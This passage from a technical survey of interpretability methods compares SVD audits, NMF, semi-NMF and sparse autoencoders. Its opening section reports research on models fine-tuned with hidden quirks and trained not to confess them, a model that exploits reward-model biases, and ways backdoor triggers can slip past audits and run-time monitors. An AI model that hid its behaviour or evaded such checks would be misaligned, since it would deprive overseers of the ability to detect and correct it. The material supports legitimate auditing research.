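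Each altered model received 15 general prompts inviting a confession. A language model acting as investigator then read the answers and proposed ten possible quirks, succeeding if one of them was right. It succeeded for 85–98% of models that had learned their quirk from synthetic documents describing it, and for 18–38%, close to the baseline, of those that had learned it from chat transcripts demonstrating it.

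The researchers give two explanations for the gap. First, documents that describe a quirk teach the model to put it into words, while transcripts only show the behaviour. Even before the training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their quirks 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the transcript-trained ones. Removing that training can't elicit a confession that the model would never have given. Second, the matrices of the transcript-trained models tend to have higher stable ranks, so the quirk and its concealment may not fall into separate singular terms.

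Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The high success rate doesn't establish the original idea, because rank-one truncation weakens the whole adapter, and the training against confession may be more fragile than the quirk. A useful comparison would be the full adapter scaled down to the same overall size as the truncated one, with all its terms kept in proportion.

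Results from a harder case fit the two-feature arithmetic. The same researchers tested a model trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. The investigator identified none of the biases with one singular term per matrix and three with two terms. With three terms it again found three, and also began to suspect that reward models were involved. It could make only ten guesses, so it could not have found all 52, but finding none with one term suggests that several behaviours had spread across several terms.

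### Access to the base model, and other limits

Subtraction requires the weights of the model that the fine-tuning started from. Another model of the same architecture won't work, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and their weight difference would then be large and meaningless. An outside auditor may have the base model when a developer fine-tunes a public release, as with many adapters shared online. If a company releases only its finished model, usually nobody outside the company can do the subtraction.

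Even with the right base model, the results depend on the traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an audit based on extreme transcripts can find only behaviours that appear in those transcripts. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs, the backdoor will still leave its direction in the weights, but no text in the sample will show what that direction does. The run-time monitor has the opposite problem, because a trigger that occurs often during calibration looks normal.

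Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights, without using the base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

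## Non-negative and semi-non-negative factorization and their assumptions

SVD picks one factorization out of many by requiring perpendicular directions, so it blends features that overlap. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) lets directions overlap but requires every entry of both factors to be non-negative. Researchers mostly apply it to activations. As before, each row of $X$ is the activation vector of one input, and $X\approx AB$. The $k$ rows of $B$ are the candidate features, which the NMF literature calls parts, and each row of $A$ gives the amount of each part in one input.

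### The objective, and why it tends to give parts

Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, popularized the method with images of faces. It minimizes the squared error while keeping both factors free of negative numbers:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-AB\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad A\ge 0,\ B\ge 0.$$

PCA and vector quantization factor the same matrix under different constraints. PCA allows negative numbers but requires perpendicular directions. Vector quantization describes each face by a single stored image, so each row of $A$ has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere.

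Parts in NMF can't cancel each other, because NMF doesn't allow subtraction. If the fit is exact, a part can therefore contain only neurons that are active on every input that uses it. For example, a part that helps to draw a clean-shaven face can't include a beard, whereas PCA can include a beard in one direction and subtract it with another.

Non-negative matrix factorization tends to find sparse parts, but Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) note in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* that later experiments didn't always find them.

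A follow-up paper by Lee and Seung, *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analyses the standard way to compute the answer. One starts from random positive numbers and alternates two updates,

$$B\leftarrow B\odot\frac{A^\top X}{A^\top AB},\qquad A\leftarrow A\odot\frac{XB^\top}{ABB^\top},$$

where the multiplication $\odot$ and the division act entry by entry. Each ratio compares the data with the current reconstruction. An entry grows when the reconstruction is too small in the places that the entry affects, and shrinks when it is too large. No entry can become negative, and an entry that reaches zero stays there. Neither update can raise the error, though the procedure can still stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The paper also gives a variant that minimizes a generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the squared error.

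### NMF on the two-feature example

In the running example, $X$ contains only the rows $f_1=(1,0)$ and $f_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Two parts $b_1$ and $b_2$ with no negative entries must lie between 0 and 90 degrees, and combining them in non-negative amounts gives only directions between them. Since $f_1$ lies at 0 degrees, the edge of the allowed region, $b_1$ must be $(1,0)$. Since $f_2$ lies at 53.1 degrees, $b_2$ can lie anywhere from 53.1 to 90 degrees. If $b_2$ has length one and angle $\theta$, then $f_2=(0.6-0.8\cot\theta)\,b_1+(0.8/\sin\theta)\,b_2$.

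| Angle of $b_2$ | $b_2$ | Amounts on an $f_1$ input | Amounts on an $f_2$ input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.1° | $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 70° | $(0.34,\ 0.94)$ | 1 and 0 | 0.31 and 0.85 |
| 90° | $(0,\ 1)$ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.8 |

All of these fit exactly. NMF does better than SVD here, since it finds $f_1$ and gives a $b_2$ that is active only on $f_2$ inputs, but it finds $f_1$ only because $f_1$ happens to lie on an axis. If we rotate both features by 10 degrees towards the vertical axis, $b_1$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 degrees. If we rotate them the other way, $f_1$ gets a negative coordinate and NMF no longer applies. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the output of NMF on it would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, which is not a problem for MLP neurons.

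### When NMF has only one answer

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explain this freedom with geometry. The non-negative combinations of the parts form a cone, which must contain every input and stay inside the region where all coordinates are non-negative. If there is room between the data and the edge of that region, widening the cone gives another factorization. Data with no zeros always leave such room, so NMF then has infinitely many exact factorizations. The only zero in the example, in $f_1$, fixes $b_1$.

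Their uniqueness theorem rests on three conditions, which translate into features and neurons as follows:

1. Every input is a non-negative sum of non-negative features.
2. Each feature has a private neuron, which is active only when that feature is present.
3. The features appear in every combination that the data could contain.

When an input lacks a feature, that feature's private neuron is zero, so the input lies on the edge of the allowed region and the cone can't widen past it. The condition on combinations ensures that there are enough different inputs of this kind for every feature. NMF with the right number of parts then has only one exact solution, up to the order and scale of the parts.

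In the example, neuron 2 is private to $f_2$, so the inputs without $f_2$ fix $b_1$. Neuron 1 responds to both features, so $f_1$ has no private neuron and $b_2$ remains free. If a third neuron responded only to $f_1$, the features would become $(1,0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8,0)$, and moving $b_2$ away from $f_1$ would require a negative third coordinate. NMF would then recover both features even though they still overlap, which is an advantage over SVD. But giving every feature a private neuron requires at least as many neurons as features, so the guarantee doesn't cover a layer that stores more features than it has neurons.

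Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on 256 images of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's code recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso is in every image, so the data don't determine which part it belongs to. A component present in every token's activations would cause the same problem.

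Another condition is separability, which Barez and colleagues describe as each feature appearing in at least one sufficiently pure example. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Group and Basis Restrictions* (2021) gives a matching formal definition, in which some of the data vectors are the parts and the rest are non-negative combinations of them. Pure examples aren't enough to make the solution of ordinary NMF unique. In the running example, each feature appears alone on half of the inputs, and $b_2$ is still free. Pure examples are enough if the method must also choose its parts from the inputs, because the only candidates are then $f_1$ and $f_2$.

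### Negative activations and semi-NMF

Transformer activations are often negative. Every coordinate of the residual stream takes both positive and negative values. GPT-2's MLP nonlinearity can output slightly negative values, and the gated MLPs of Llama and Gemma multiply the output of their nonlinearity by a second set of numbers that can have either sign.

One fix is to add a constant large enough to make all the data non-negative. When Ding and colleagues did this on Wave, a small mixed-sign dataset, semi-NMF's accuracy at recovering known classes fell from 0.590 to 0.503. There is also a geometric reason to expect trouble. Adding 1 to every coordinate of the running example turns the two inputs into $(2,1)$ and $(1.6,1.8)$, which contain no zeros, so $b_1$ can now lie anywhere between 0 and 26.6 degrees.

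Semi-NMF, which Ding and colleagues introduced, keeps the amounts $A$ non-negative and lets the parts $B$ have any sign. It also removes the dependence on coordinates, because rotating the activations rotates the parts and leaves the amounts unchanged. Their algorithm is:

1. Run k-means clustering on the activation vectors. Set $A_{ij}$ to 1 if input $i$ is in cluster $j$ and to 0 otherwise, then add 0.2 to every entry.
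2. With $A$ fixed, set $B=(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top X$, the ordinary least-squares solution.
3. With $B$ fixed, update the amounts by

$$A\leftarrow A\odot\sqrt{\frac{[XB^\top]^+ + A\,[BB^\top]^-}{[XB^\top]^- + A\,[BB^\top]^+}},$$

where $[M]^+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and $[M]^-$ keeps the sizes of the negative ones.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

The small constant in step 1 matters because the update multiplies, so an amount that starts at zero would stay there. Neither step can raise the error, but the result is a local minimum that depends on the starting point. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, compared starting points on Llama 3.1 8B's MLP activations. A k-means start took about 1,500 iterations on average and a random start about 3,300, with large variation between layers.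 The features scored about equally well, but this doesn't show that the two starts found the same ones.

K-means is the special case of semi-NMF in which each input belongs entirely to one cluster. Each row of $A$ then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the rows of $B$ are the cluster centres, and $\|X-AB\|_F^2$ is the k-means objective. Semi-NMF lets an input contain several parts in different amounts, which suits activations because a token can be a verb, in French and inside a quotation at once.

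The constraint that remains is weak. Suppose that $x=\sum_{j=1}^{r} a_jb_j$ with some negative amounts. Add one further part, $b_{r+1}=-\sum_j b_j$, and pick $t\ge 0$ large enough that every $a_j+t$ is non-negative. Then

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{r}(a_j+t)\,b_j+t\,b_{r+1},$$

so any matrix of rank $r$ has an exact semi-NMF with at most $r+1$ parts. This holds whatever directions one begins with, including those from PCA. In a small example by Ding and colleagues, semi-NMF with two parts had an error of 0.27944, against 0.27940 for the SVD, which is the lowest that any two directions can reach. Exact fits are easy to find, but *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) shows that finding the best approximate fit is much harder in general.

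In the two-feature example, semi-NMF also lets $b_1$ vary. It can lie anywhere at or below 0 degrees, and $b_2$ anywhere at or above 53.1 degrees, as long as the two are less than 180 degrees apart. This again allows the misleading direction $(-0.4,0.8)$, whose removal turns $f_2$ into $f_1$. The two singular vectors can't serve as the two parts, because an $f_2$ input contains a negative amount of $(0.447,-0.894)$. They can if a third part is added, because the parts can then include both that vector and its opposite.

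### Adding sparsity

Requiring each input to use as few parts as possible selects $f_1$ and $f_2$ in this example, as it does for SAEs, because only these two describe every input with a single part.

A penalty on the total amount has the same effect if the parts have length one. By the triangle inequality, the amounts in any exact description of $x$ add up to at least $\|x\|$, with equality only if every part in use points along $x$. On an $f_2$ input, the amounts add up to 1.4 with $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$, compared with 1 for the true features.

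Non-negativity doesn't produce this sparsity by itself. Ding and colleagues ran semi-NMF on seven ordinary datasets, including news articles and radar readings, and between 82% and 99.9% of the amounts were nonzero. They also proposed convex NMF, which requires each part to be a weighted average of inputs, and it left 49–64% nonzero. Convex NMF recovers $f_1$ and $f_2$ exactly, because averages can't lie outside the range of the data and the cone still has to reach both ends of it. However, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of inputs, which makes it impractical for millions of tokens.

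### What has to be true of the features

Four things have to hold before the parts are features of the model:

- Features only add and never cancel.
- Enough inputs show each feature nearly alone.
- A feature is a fixed group of neurons.
- The researcher knows the number of parts.

Non-negative amounts suit a property that is either absent or present to some degree. If a model stores fire and ice, for example, as opposite directions along one line, semi-NMF needs a separate part for each direction. This uses more parts, but unlike SVD, it gives each direction its own label. Semi-NMF still allows cancellation, because the parts can have negative entries. When an $f_2$ input contains one unit each of $(1,0)$ and $(-0.4,0.8)$, the second cancels 0.4 of the first's contribution to neuron 1.

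Subtracting the mean activation, a usual step before PCA, conflicts with the assumption that features only add. In the example, the mean is $(0.8,0.4)$ and the centred inputs are $(0.2,-0.4)$ and $(-0.2,0.4)$. Semi-NMF with two parts now has a unique exact solution, but its parts point along $f_1-f_2$ and $f_2-f_1$ instead of $f_1$ and $f_2$, even though each part is active only on inputs with the matching feature.

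The need for nearly pure examples is harder to get around. Suppose $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$, so the inputs are $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2=(1.6,0.8)$. The sparsest pair of parts is then $f_1$ and a direction along $(1.6,0.8)$, which a researcher would label "$f_2$" with no errors on this data. Removing that direction would delete both features. No choice of algorithm helps, since the activations don't show what $f_2$ looks like alone. The choice of text matters more. Shafran and colleagues had a language model write ten sentences on each of 20 concepts. That probably gives a larger number of nearly pure examples than ordinary web text, but it also makes the results depend on which concepts they sampled.

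The idea that a feature is a fixed group of neurons comes from applying the method to MLP activations, where each part is a pattern over neurons. Shafran and colleagues enforce it during training by keeping the largest 1% of each part's entries and setting the rest to zero, which leaves about 140 neurons per part in Llama 3.1 8B. This makes the parts sparse rather than the amounts, and the two kinds of sparsity can conflict. If the rule allowed only one neuron per part in the running example, semi-NMF would return $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. These parts fit the data exactly and are as sparse as possible, but an $f_2$ input needs both of them, and neither part is $f_2$.

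They also tried keeping 5% and 10% of the entries, and concluded that 1% was best for both detecting concepts and steering. Their results support this only for steering, where 1% scored highest in all five layers they tested. They scored detection by comparing a part's response to sentences about its concept with its response to neutral ones, and 10% scored highest in four of six layers. The differences were small compared with the spread between features. All three settings produce sparse parts, so the comparison can't show whether features are small groups of neurons.

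### Choosing the number of parts

NMF and semi-NMF merge features when $k$ is too small. With $k=1$, both represent the running example with the single direction $(0.894,0.447)$, halfway between the features, and every input contains the same amount of it. This solution is the first term of the SVD, since that term already has no negative entries.

The reconstruction error doesn't reliably show that $k$ is too small. If we add a feature $f_3=(-0.6,0.8)$ that is active on its own inputs, semi-NMF can fit all three kinds of input with zero error using only two parts, $f_1$ and $f_3$. It represents $f_2$ as the mixture $1.2f_1+f_3$ instead of giving it its own part. The only reason to use a third part is a preference for sparse amounts. With that preference, semi-NMF can return more parts than there are dimensions, which neither PCA nor SVD can do.

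Too many parts cause different errors. An extra part can duplicate an existing one, so that some $f_1$ inputs use one copy and some use the other. It can also represent a combination of features. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are sometimes active together, those inputs need two parts with a total amount of 2. A third part along $f_1+f_2$ can represent them alone with an amount of 1.79, which lowers the sparsity penalty even though that direction isn't a feature.

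Shafran and colleagues tried $k=100$, 200, 300 and 400 on the MLPs of three language models. Larger values gave better detection scores in most layers, but in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the scores fell as $k$ rose, which they suggest is because $k$ had exceeded the number of meaningful concepts there. The score measures how well a part singles out its concept, which may favour narrow parts, so it doesn't establish a correct $k$. When they factorized the parts themselves with a smaller $k$, parts for single weekdays merged into broader ones. $k$ may be better treated as setting the level of detail, with several useful values, than as the one true number of features.

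### How the assumptions compare with those of a sparse autoencoder

SAEs also use non-negative amounts. *DUNE* (2026) added a penalty on the total amount to semi-NMF to get a baseline for SAEs, which makes the objective almost the same as an SAE's. Most of the doubts above, including those about pure examples and combinations, then apply to both methods.

| | Semi-NMF | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
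| How it finds the amounts | Solves for them on each input | Computes them in one step with a trained encoder |
| What makes the amounts sparse | Nothing, unless one adds a penalty | A penalty, a threshold or a cap on active directions |
| Number of directions | 100–400 in Shafran and colleagues' tests | Often 10,000–100,000 |
| Memory for the amounts | Grows with the number of tokens | Needs only the current batch |

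The main difference is the encoder, which computes every amount as a linear function of the activations followed by a nonlinearity. This limits how well it can separate overlapping directions. The SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix to encode and decode. If its rows are $f_1$ and $f_2$, an input of $f_1$ gives amounts of 1 and 0.6 before the bias. A bias of $-0.6$ on both removes the false 0.6 but also cuts the true amount to 0.4. Semi-NMF gives 1 and 0 with the same directions because it solves for both amounts together. Later SAEs, such as those in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), have separate encoder and decoder matrices and could solve this example exactly. However, when there are more features than dimensions, no single linear step can undo all the overlap, and the encoder may miss the sparsest description.

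In return, an SAE can process new text almost immediately, whereas semi-NMF has to solve a small optimization problem for every new token. Shafran and colleagues avoid the optimization in their tests by measuring the cosine similarity between a part and the activations. This is fast, but it brings the leak back, because an $f_1$ input has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f_2$ even if the factorization is perfect.

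SAEs also control sparsity more directly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) trains SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a penalty on total activation. The SAEs in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) use either a learned threshold for each direction or a fixed cap on the number of active directions, which leaves hundreds active out of 10,000 to 100,000.

Memory limits the size of semi-NMF. The standard algorithm stores a number for every part on every token, and *DUNE* could fit only 400,000 tokens on a GPU when it used eight times as many parts as dimensions. For a layer with 1,000 dimensions, that would be 3.2 billion numbers, or about 13 gigabytes. An SAE of the same size has about 16 million weights, however many tokens it trains on. Processing the data in batches could remove this limit, but Shafran and colleagues left scaling beyond 500 parts to future work.

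Semi-NMF is easier to fit than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on small datasets. Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 directions on the same few sentences they used for semi-NMF. Weak sparsity penalties gave directions that were active almost everywhere, and strong ones left many directions that never activated. They trained 252 SAEs and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints to find usable ones.

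## What non-negative factorization has found in transformers

Researchers applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to image networks before language models. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Chris Olah and colleagues used NMF to sort an image classifier's neurons into a few groups, to give people fewer things to inspect. Many image networks apply a ReLU in every layer, so their activations contain no negative numbers and NMF works on them without adjustment.

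### From image networks to BERT

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network is convolutional, and each of its 20 blocks represents each of the 64 squares by 256 non-negative numbers. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) collected these numbers for 10,000 positions, which gives a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each block, and factored each matrix into 36 parts.

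McGrath and colleagues then plotted how much of each part was present on each square of the board. One part in the first block marked diagonal moves of at most three squares, which makes sense in a network that passes information between neighbouring squares. A part in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most parts in later blocks remained unexplained. The researchers suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of parts, that later activations may no longer line up with squares, or that some parts are too complex to understand without the earlier layers. They also say that even the readable parts need to be checked quantitatively, ideally by intervening on the input.

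Jay Alammar brought NMF to language models in 2020 with Ecco, an open-source tool that groups the neurons active on a passage of text. Sajjad and colleagues class the method as local, meaning it describes neurons on one example and may not reflect their role across a corpus. They also rate its scalability as low and note that a person has to interpret the groups and that the method does not connect them to the model's predictions.

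The first large factorization of a transformer's hidden states that Barez and colleagues describe comes from *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The study collected the 768-dimensional vectors from all 12 layers of BERT and fitted one set of directions to all of them, because each layer adds to the residual stream and a direction written early should still be there later. The method was semi-NMF with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Cunningham and colleagues used almost the same objective for their SAEs two years later, but with an encoder. Yun and colleagues also gave common words less weight in the fit, so that "the" and "a" would not dominate it.

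Yun and colleagues measured how strongly each layer used a direction by averaging the direction's 1,000 largest amounts in that layer. Some directions peaked in early layers, and these usually stood for one meaning of one word. One stood for "left" in the sense of departing. In layer 0, its strongest examples also included left-hand sides and left wings, but by layer 4 they included only the verb. On a corpus with labelled parts of speech, Yun and colleagues used the amount of this direction alone to predict whether "left" was a verb.

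| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction's amount at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Older part-of-speech tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

The direction does impressively well for one found without labels, but it has an advantage over the two taggers. They have to label every word in the language, whereas Yun and colleagues picked this direction because it suited this one word, and fitted the final classifier on labelled examples.

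Directions that peaked in later layers represented patterns in phrases. One responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. In layers 4 and 6, none of its 200 strongest examples fitted that description, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Another responded to repeated text, whatever the text was.

Yun and colleagues also tested the label "consecutive adjectives" by editing a sentence. The original, a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", gave an amount of 9.5. Swapping in other positive adjectives gave 9.2, and an unrelated sentence gave 0. They take this as confirmation of the label, but two other edits cast doubt on it. Four neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" and "electronic", gave only 6.2, while deleting three of the original adjectives gave 7.8. If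 the direction responded only to runs of adjectives, the longer run should have scored higher. It seems to respond at least partly to the language of reviews.

All of this evidence comes from inputs. Yun and colleagues did not test whether removing or adding a direction changes BERT's output, so their directions are still candidate features.

### Semi-NMF on MLP activations

Shafran and colleagues added the missing interventions and factorized a different part of the model: the MLP activations after the nonlinearity and before the output weights. They used GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each row of the matrix is a token and each column is a neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer. The text was 200 sentences, so the matrix probably had only a few thousand rows, fewer than its columns.

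Most tests used 100 parts per layer. The sparsity rule kept 1% of each part's entries, or 5% in GPT-2, which has fewer neurons. Each part $b$ is therefore a small, weighted group of neurons, and multiplying it by the MLP's output weights gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream, $f = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,b$. The factorization thus gives both a pattern to look for in the neurons and a direction to steer with.

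To label each part, Shafran and colleagues took the tokens with the largest amounts of it, along with the surrounding words, and asked GPT-4o-mini what they had in common. Labels for parts in Llama included the word "resonate", implementing or establishing something, and historical documentation.

To check a label, they had the model write five sentences that fitted it and five neutral ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the part and the activations at every token, kept the highest value in each sentence, and averaged these values over each group of sentences. The detection score is

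$$S = \log\frac{\text{average for fitting sentences}}{\text{average for neutral sentences}},$$

so zero means that the part responds equally to both. The averages for Llama with 100 parts were as follows.

| Layer | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.48 |

If the logarithm is natural, the part was about 20 times as similar to fitting sentences as to neutral ones in layer 0, but only 1.6 times as similar in layer 31. Scores varied a lot between parts, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.7. More than three quarters of the parts scored above zero across the layers and models shown.

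To test steering, they gave the model the prompt "I think that" and added a multiple of the part's direction while it generated text. They tried both signs of the direction at seven strengths, each set to shift the model's predictions by a chosen amount. With eight samples per setting, this produced 112 continuations per part. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2, separately for fluency and for how well it expressed the labelled concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best combination of strength and sign, so it is low if either rating is low.

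In Llama, the parts' average steering score was 0.10 in layer 0, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in layer 31. The maximum score is 2, so even in the best layer the typical part steered weakly. Early layers did worst because changes there easily ruined the model's fluency.

Shafran and colleagues compared these scores with three baselines:

- **Public SAEs:** 100 random directions per layer from large SAEs trained on MLP outputs (Llama Scope and Gemma Scope).
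- **Matched SAEs:** SAEs with 100 directions, trained on the same activations of the same 200 sentences.
- **Difference in means:** a supervised method that takes the average representation of 72 sentences about a concept and subtracts the average of 72 neutral ones.

Semi-NMF detected concepts about as well as the public SAEs or better, and better than the matched SAEs. It also beat both kinds of SAE at steering in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference in means. The paper shows the baselines' scores only in charts, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

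### How fair the comparison is

The public SAEs decompose the MLP's output to the residual stream, while semi-NMF decomposes the neuron activations. The difference matters because neurons have a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits tracing how a model performs a task were about 100 times smaller when built from neuron activations than from MLP outputs. Semi-NMF may owe part of its lead to where it is applied, and an SAE trained on neuron activations might share the advantage.

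The matched SAEs do use the neurons, but they were trained on only 200 sentences, while SAEs normally train on many millions of tokens. Outperforming them on so little data doesn't show how the two methods compare when both have enough. Neither baseline separates the effect of the method from the effects of location and data.

The detection score may also favour the neurons. Shafran and colleagues used cosine similarity to make the methods comparable because it removes differences in length, but chance similarity depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.008 for Llama's 14,336 neurons and 0.016 for its 4,096-dimensional MLP output. If neutral sentences scored at chance level in both spaces, this difference alone would give the neurons an advantage of about 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. Real activations are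 far from random, so the actual advantage could be larger or smaller. Cosine similarity also bypasses the SAE's encoder, whose bias or threshold exists partly to suppress weak overlaps.

The concepts were also chosen differently. Semi-NMF produced 100 parts from sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 clear concepts. The SAE directions were a random sample from a dictionary learned on general text, which can include many directions for punctuation, formatting or rare contexts that are hard to express after "I think that". Each method was scored against its own labels, so a poor label lowers the score of a good direction. The detection labels for the public SAEs came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, while the parts got new labels.

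Shafran and colleagues ran difference in means on both sets of concepts, which helps because a gap between its two scores would show that one set was easier. It doesn't fix the random sampling, since someone who wanted to steer a model with an SAE would not pick a direction at random. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right features, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

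Supervision also gave the baseline, difference in means, less of an advantage than one might expect, because in later layers Shafran and colleagues relabelled every direction using the words that it raised or lowered most in the vocabulary projection. Steering in those layers therefore tests whether adding a direction produces the kind of words that the direction already points to. This is a reasonable way to check that the remaining layers don't cancel the effect, but it gives difference in means no credit for representing the concept in its training sentences, which is all that the labels contributed.

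GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, the labels and the test sentences, and rated the results. Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8, so the ratings are probably sound. A bigger concern is that the same model wrote both the training and test sentences, which favours the parts over SAEs trained on general text.

### What the two scores reward in the two-feature example

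Even a fair comparison on these scores could favour the wrong directions. In the running example, $f_1=(1,0)$ and $f_2=(0.6,0.8)$, and the data leave the second part $b_2$ free to lie anywhere from 53.1 to 90 degrees, even under ordinary NMF. Suppose that fitting sentences contain $f_2$ and neutral ones contain $f_1$. The detection score of $b_2$ is then:

| Angle of $b_2$ | Similarity to $f_2$ | Similarity to $f_1$ | Detection score |
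|---|---|---|---|
| 53.1° (the true feature) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 70° | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| 80° | 0.89 | 0.17 | 1.64 |
| 90° | 0.8 | 0 | infinite |

The true feature gets the lowest score. The ratio improves as the direction turns away from $f_1$, because the similarity to $f_1$ shrinks faster than the similarity to $f_2$.

Steering has a similar problem. Adding $f_2$ to an $f_1$ input gives $(1.6, 0.8)$, which the next layer's matrix turns into $(1.6, 1.6)$, so the two features are equal. Adding the misleading direction $(-0.4, 0.8)$ instead gives exactly $f_2$, and the second feature comes out larger. The true direction needs a strength above 1 to make the second feature larger. Difference in means also returns the misleading direction, since $f_2-f_1=(-0.4,0.8)$. A direction can therefore score well on steering because it swaps one feature for another, and a part that beats the supervised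 baseline is not necessarily closer to the model's own feature.

### Neurons that related features share

Shafran and colleagues also used the parts to study how MLP neurons combine. Each part is a short list of neurons, so they could count how many neurons two parts had in common. The seven parts for the days of the week shared many more neurons with one another than with a random selection of other parts. The overlap was especially strong between Saturday and Sunday, and among the five working days.

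They then separated the core neurons, which all seven parts share, from the neurons exclusive to each day. In GPT-2 Large, with the prompt "I think that", they amplified one set at a time and recorded how the scores of the seven day names changed.

| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | – |
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
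| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The other three days behaved similarly. Of the 42 effects on non-matching days, 40 were negative, and the two exceptions involved adjacent days (Thursday's neurons raised "Wednesday" and Saturday's raised "Sunday"). Tuesday's neurons worked mostly by lowering the other days.

This is the most interesting result in the paper because it comes from an intervention that tests a prediction about the parts' internal structure. The experiment has no control with random neurons, but an arbitrary group of neurons would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

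Shafran and colleagues conclude that the model builds specific concepts out of general ones, with a common set of neurons for "day" and further neurons for each particular day. The factorization doesn't establish this, because the same activations can be split into non-negative parts in more than one way. If $c$ is the pattern shared by all the days and $e_{\text{Mon}}$ the pattern exclusive to Monday, a Monday token can be written exactly as one unit of a single part, $c+e_{\text{Mon}}$, or as one unit each of $c$ and $e_{\text{Mon}}$. Seven overlapping day features would therefore give the same activations as one general feature with seven refinements, and the same results when the neurons are amplified.

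SAEs show a related effect called feature splitting, in which one direction in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects how the model combines neurons, and isn't necessarily a by-product of SAE training.

They tested for such hierarchies more widely with 873 sentences about everyday objects and their components, such as cars and tires. They fitted 500 parts to the activations, factorized those into 200 broader ones, and linked each broad "parent" to the narrow "children" that contributed most to it. They then steered with each part and listed the tokens whose scores rose most. On average, 46% of the tokens that the children promoted in Llama were also on the parent's list, compared with 5% for randomly paired parts. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. Children of the same parent promoted almost entirely different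 tokens from one another.

I think the control is too weak to support their claim of strong evidence that the hierarchies belong to the model and are not artefacts of the method. The second factorization approximates each child as a non-negative mixture of parents, so a parent tends to resemble an average of its children. An average of several directions will promote many of the same tokens as the directions themselves, whether or not the model organizes them into a hierarchy. A better control would average the same number of unrelated children and measure how many of their tokens the average promotes.

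### Work since 2025 and the missing comparison

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, including Or Shafran and Mor Geva, is more cautious than the 2025 paper and notes that there are still few systematic comparisons at large scale. Neither DUNE nor ROTATE provides one, because DUNE used semi-NMF only as a baseline on limited data and ROTATE decomposes neuron weights.

A comparison that settled the question would train both methods on the same MLP activations, from at least tens of millions of tokens of general text, with the same number of directions. Semi-NMF would have to process the data in batches. The comparison would then test both methods on finding the same concepts, from a list fixed in advance. A k-means baseline would also help. If steering with its clusters worked as well as steering with semi-NMF's parts, allowing several parts per token would have contributed little.

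Scale could change the result in either direction. General text contains thousands of features, many of which rarely occur alone, so semi-NMF would lose the nearly pure examples that probably helped it here. But more text would also include more unusual combinations of features, which help separate those that always occur together in a small sample.

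## The local interaction basis: directions chosen by their effect on the next layer

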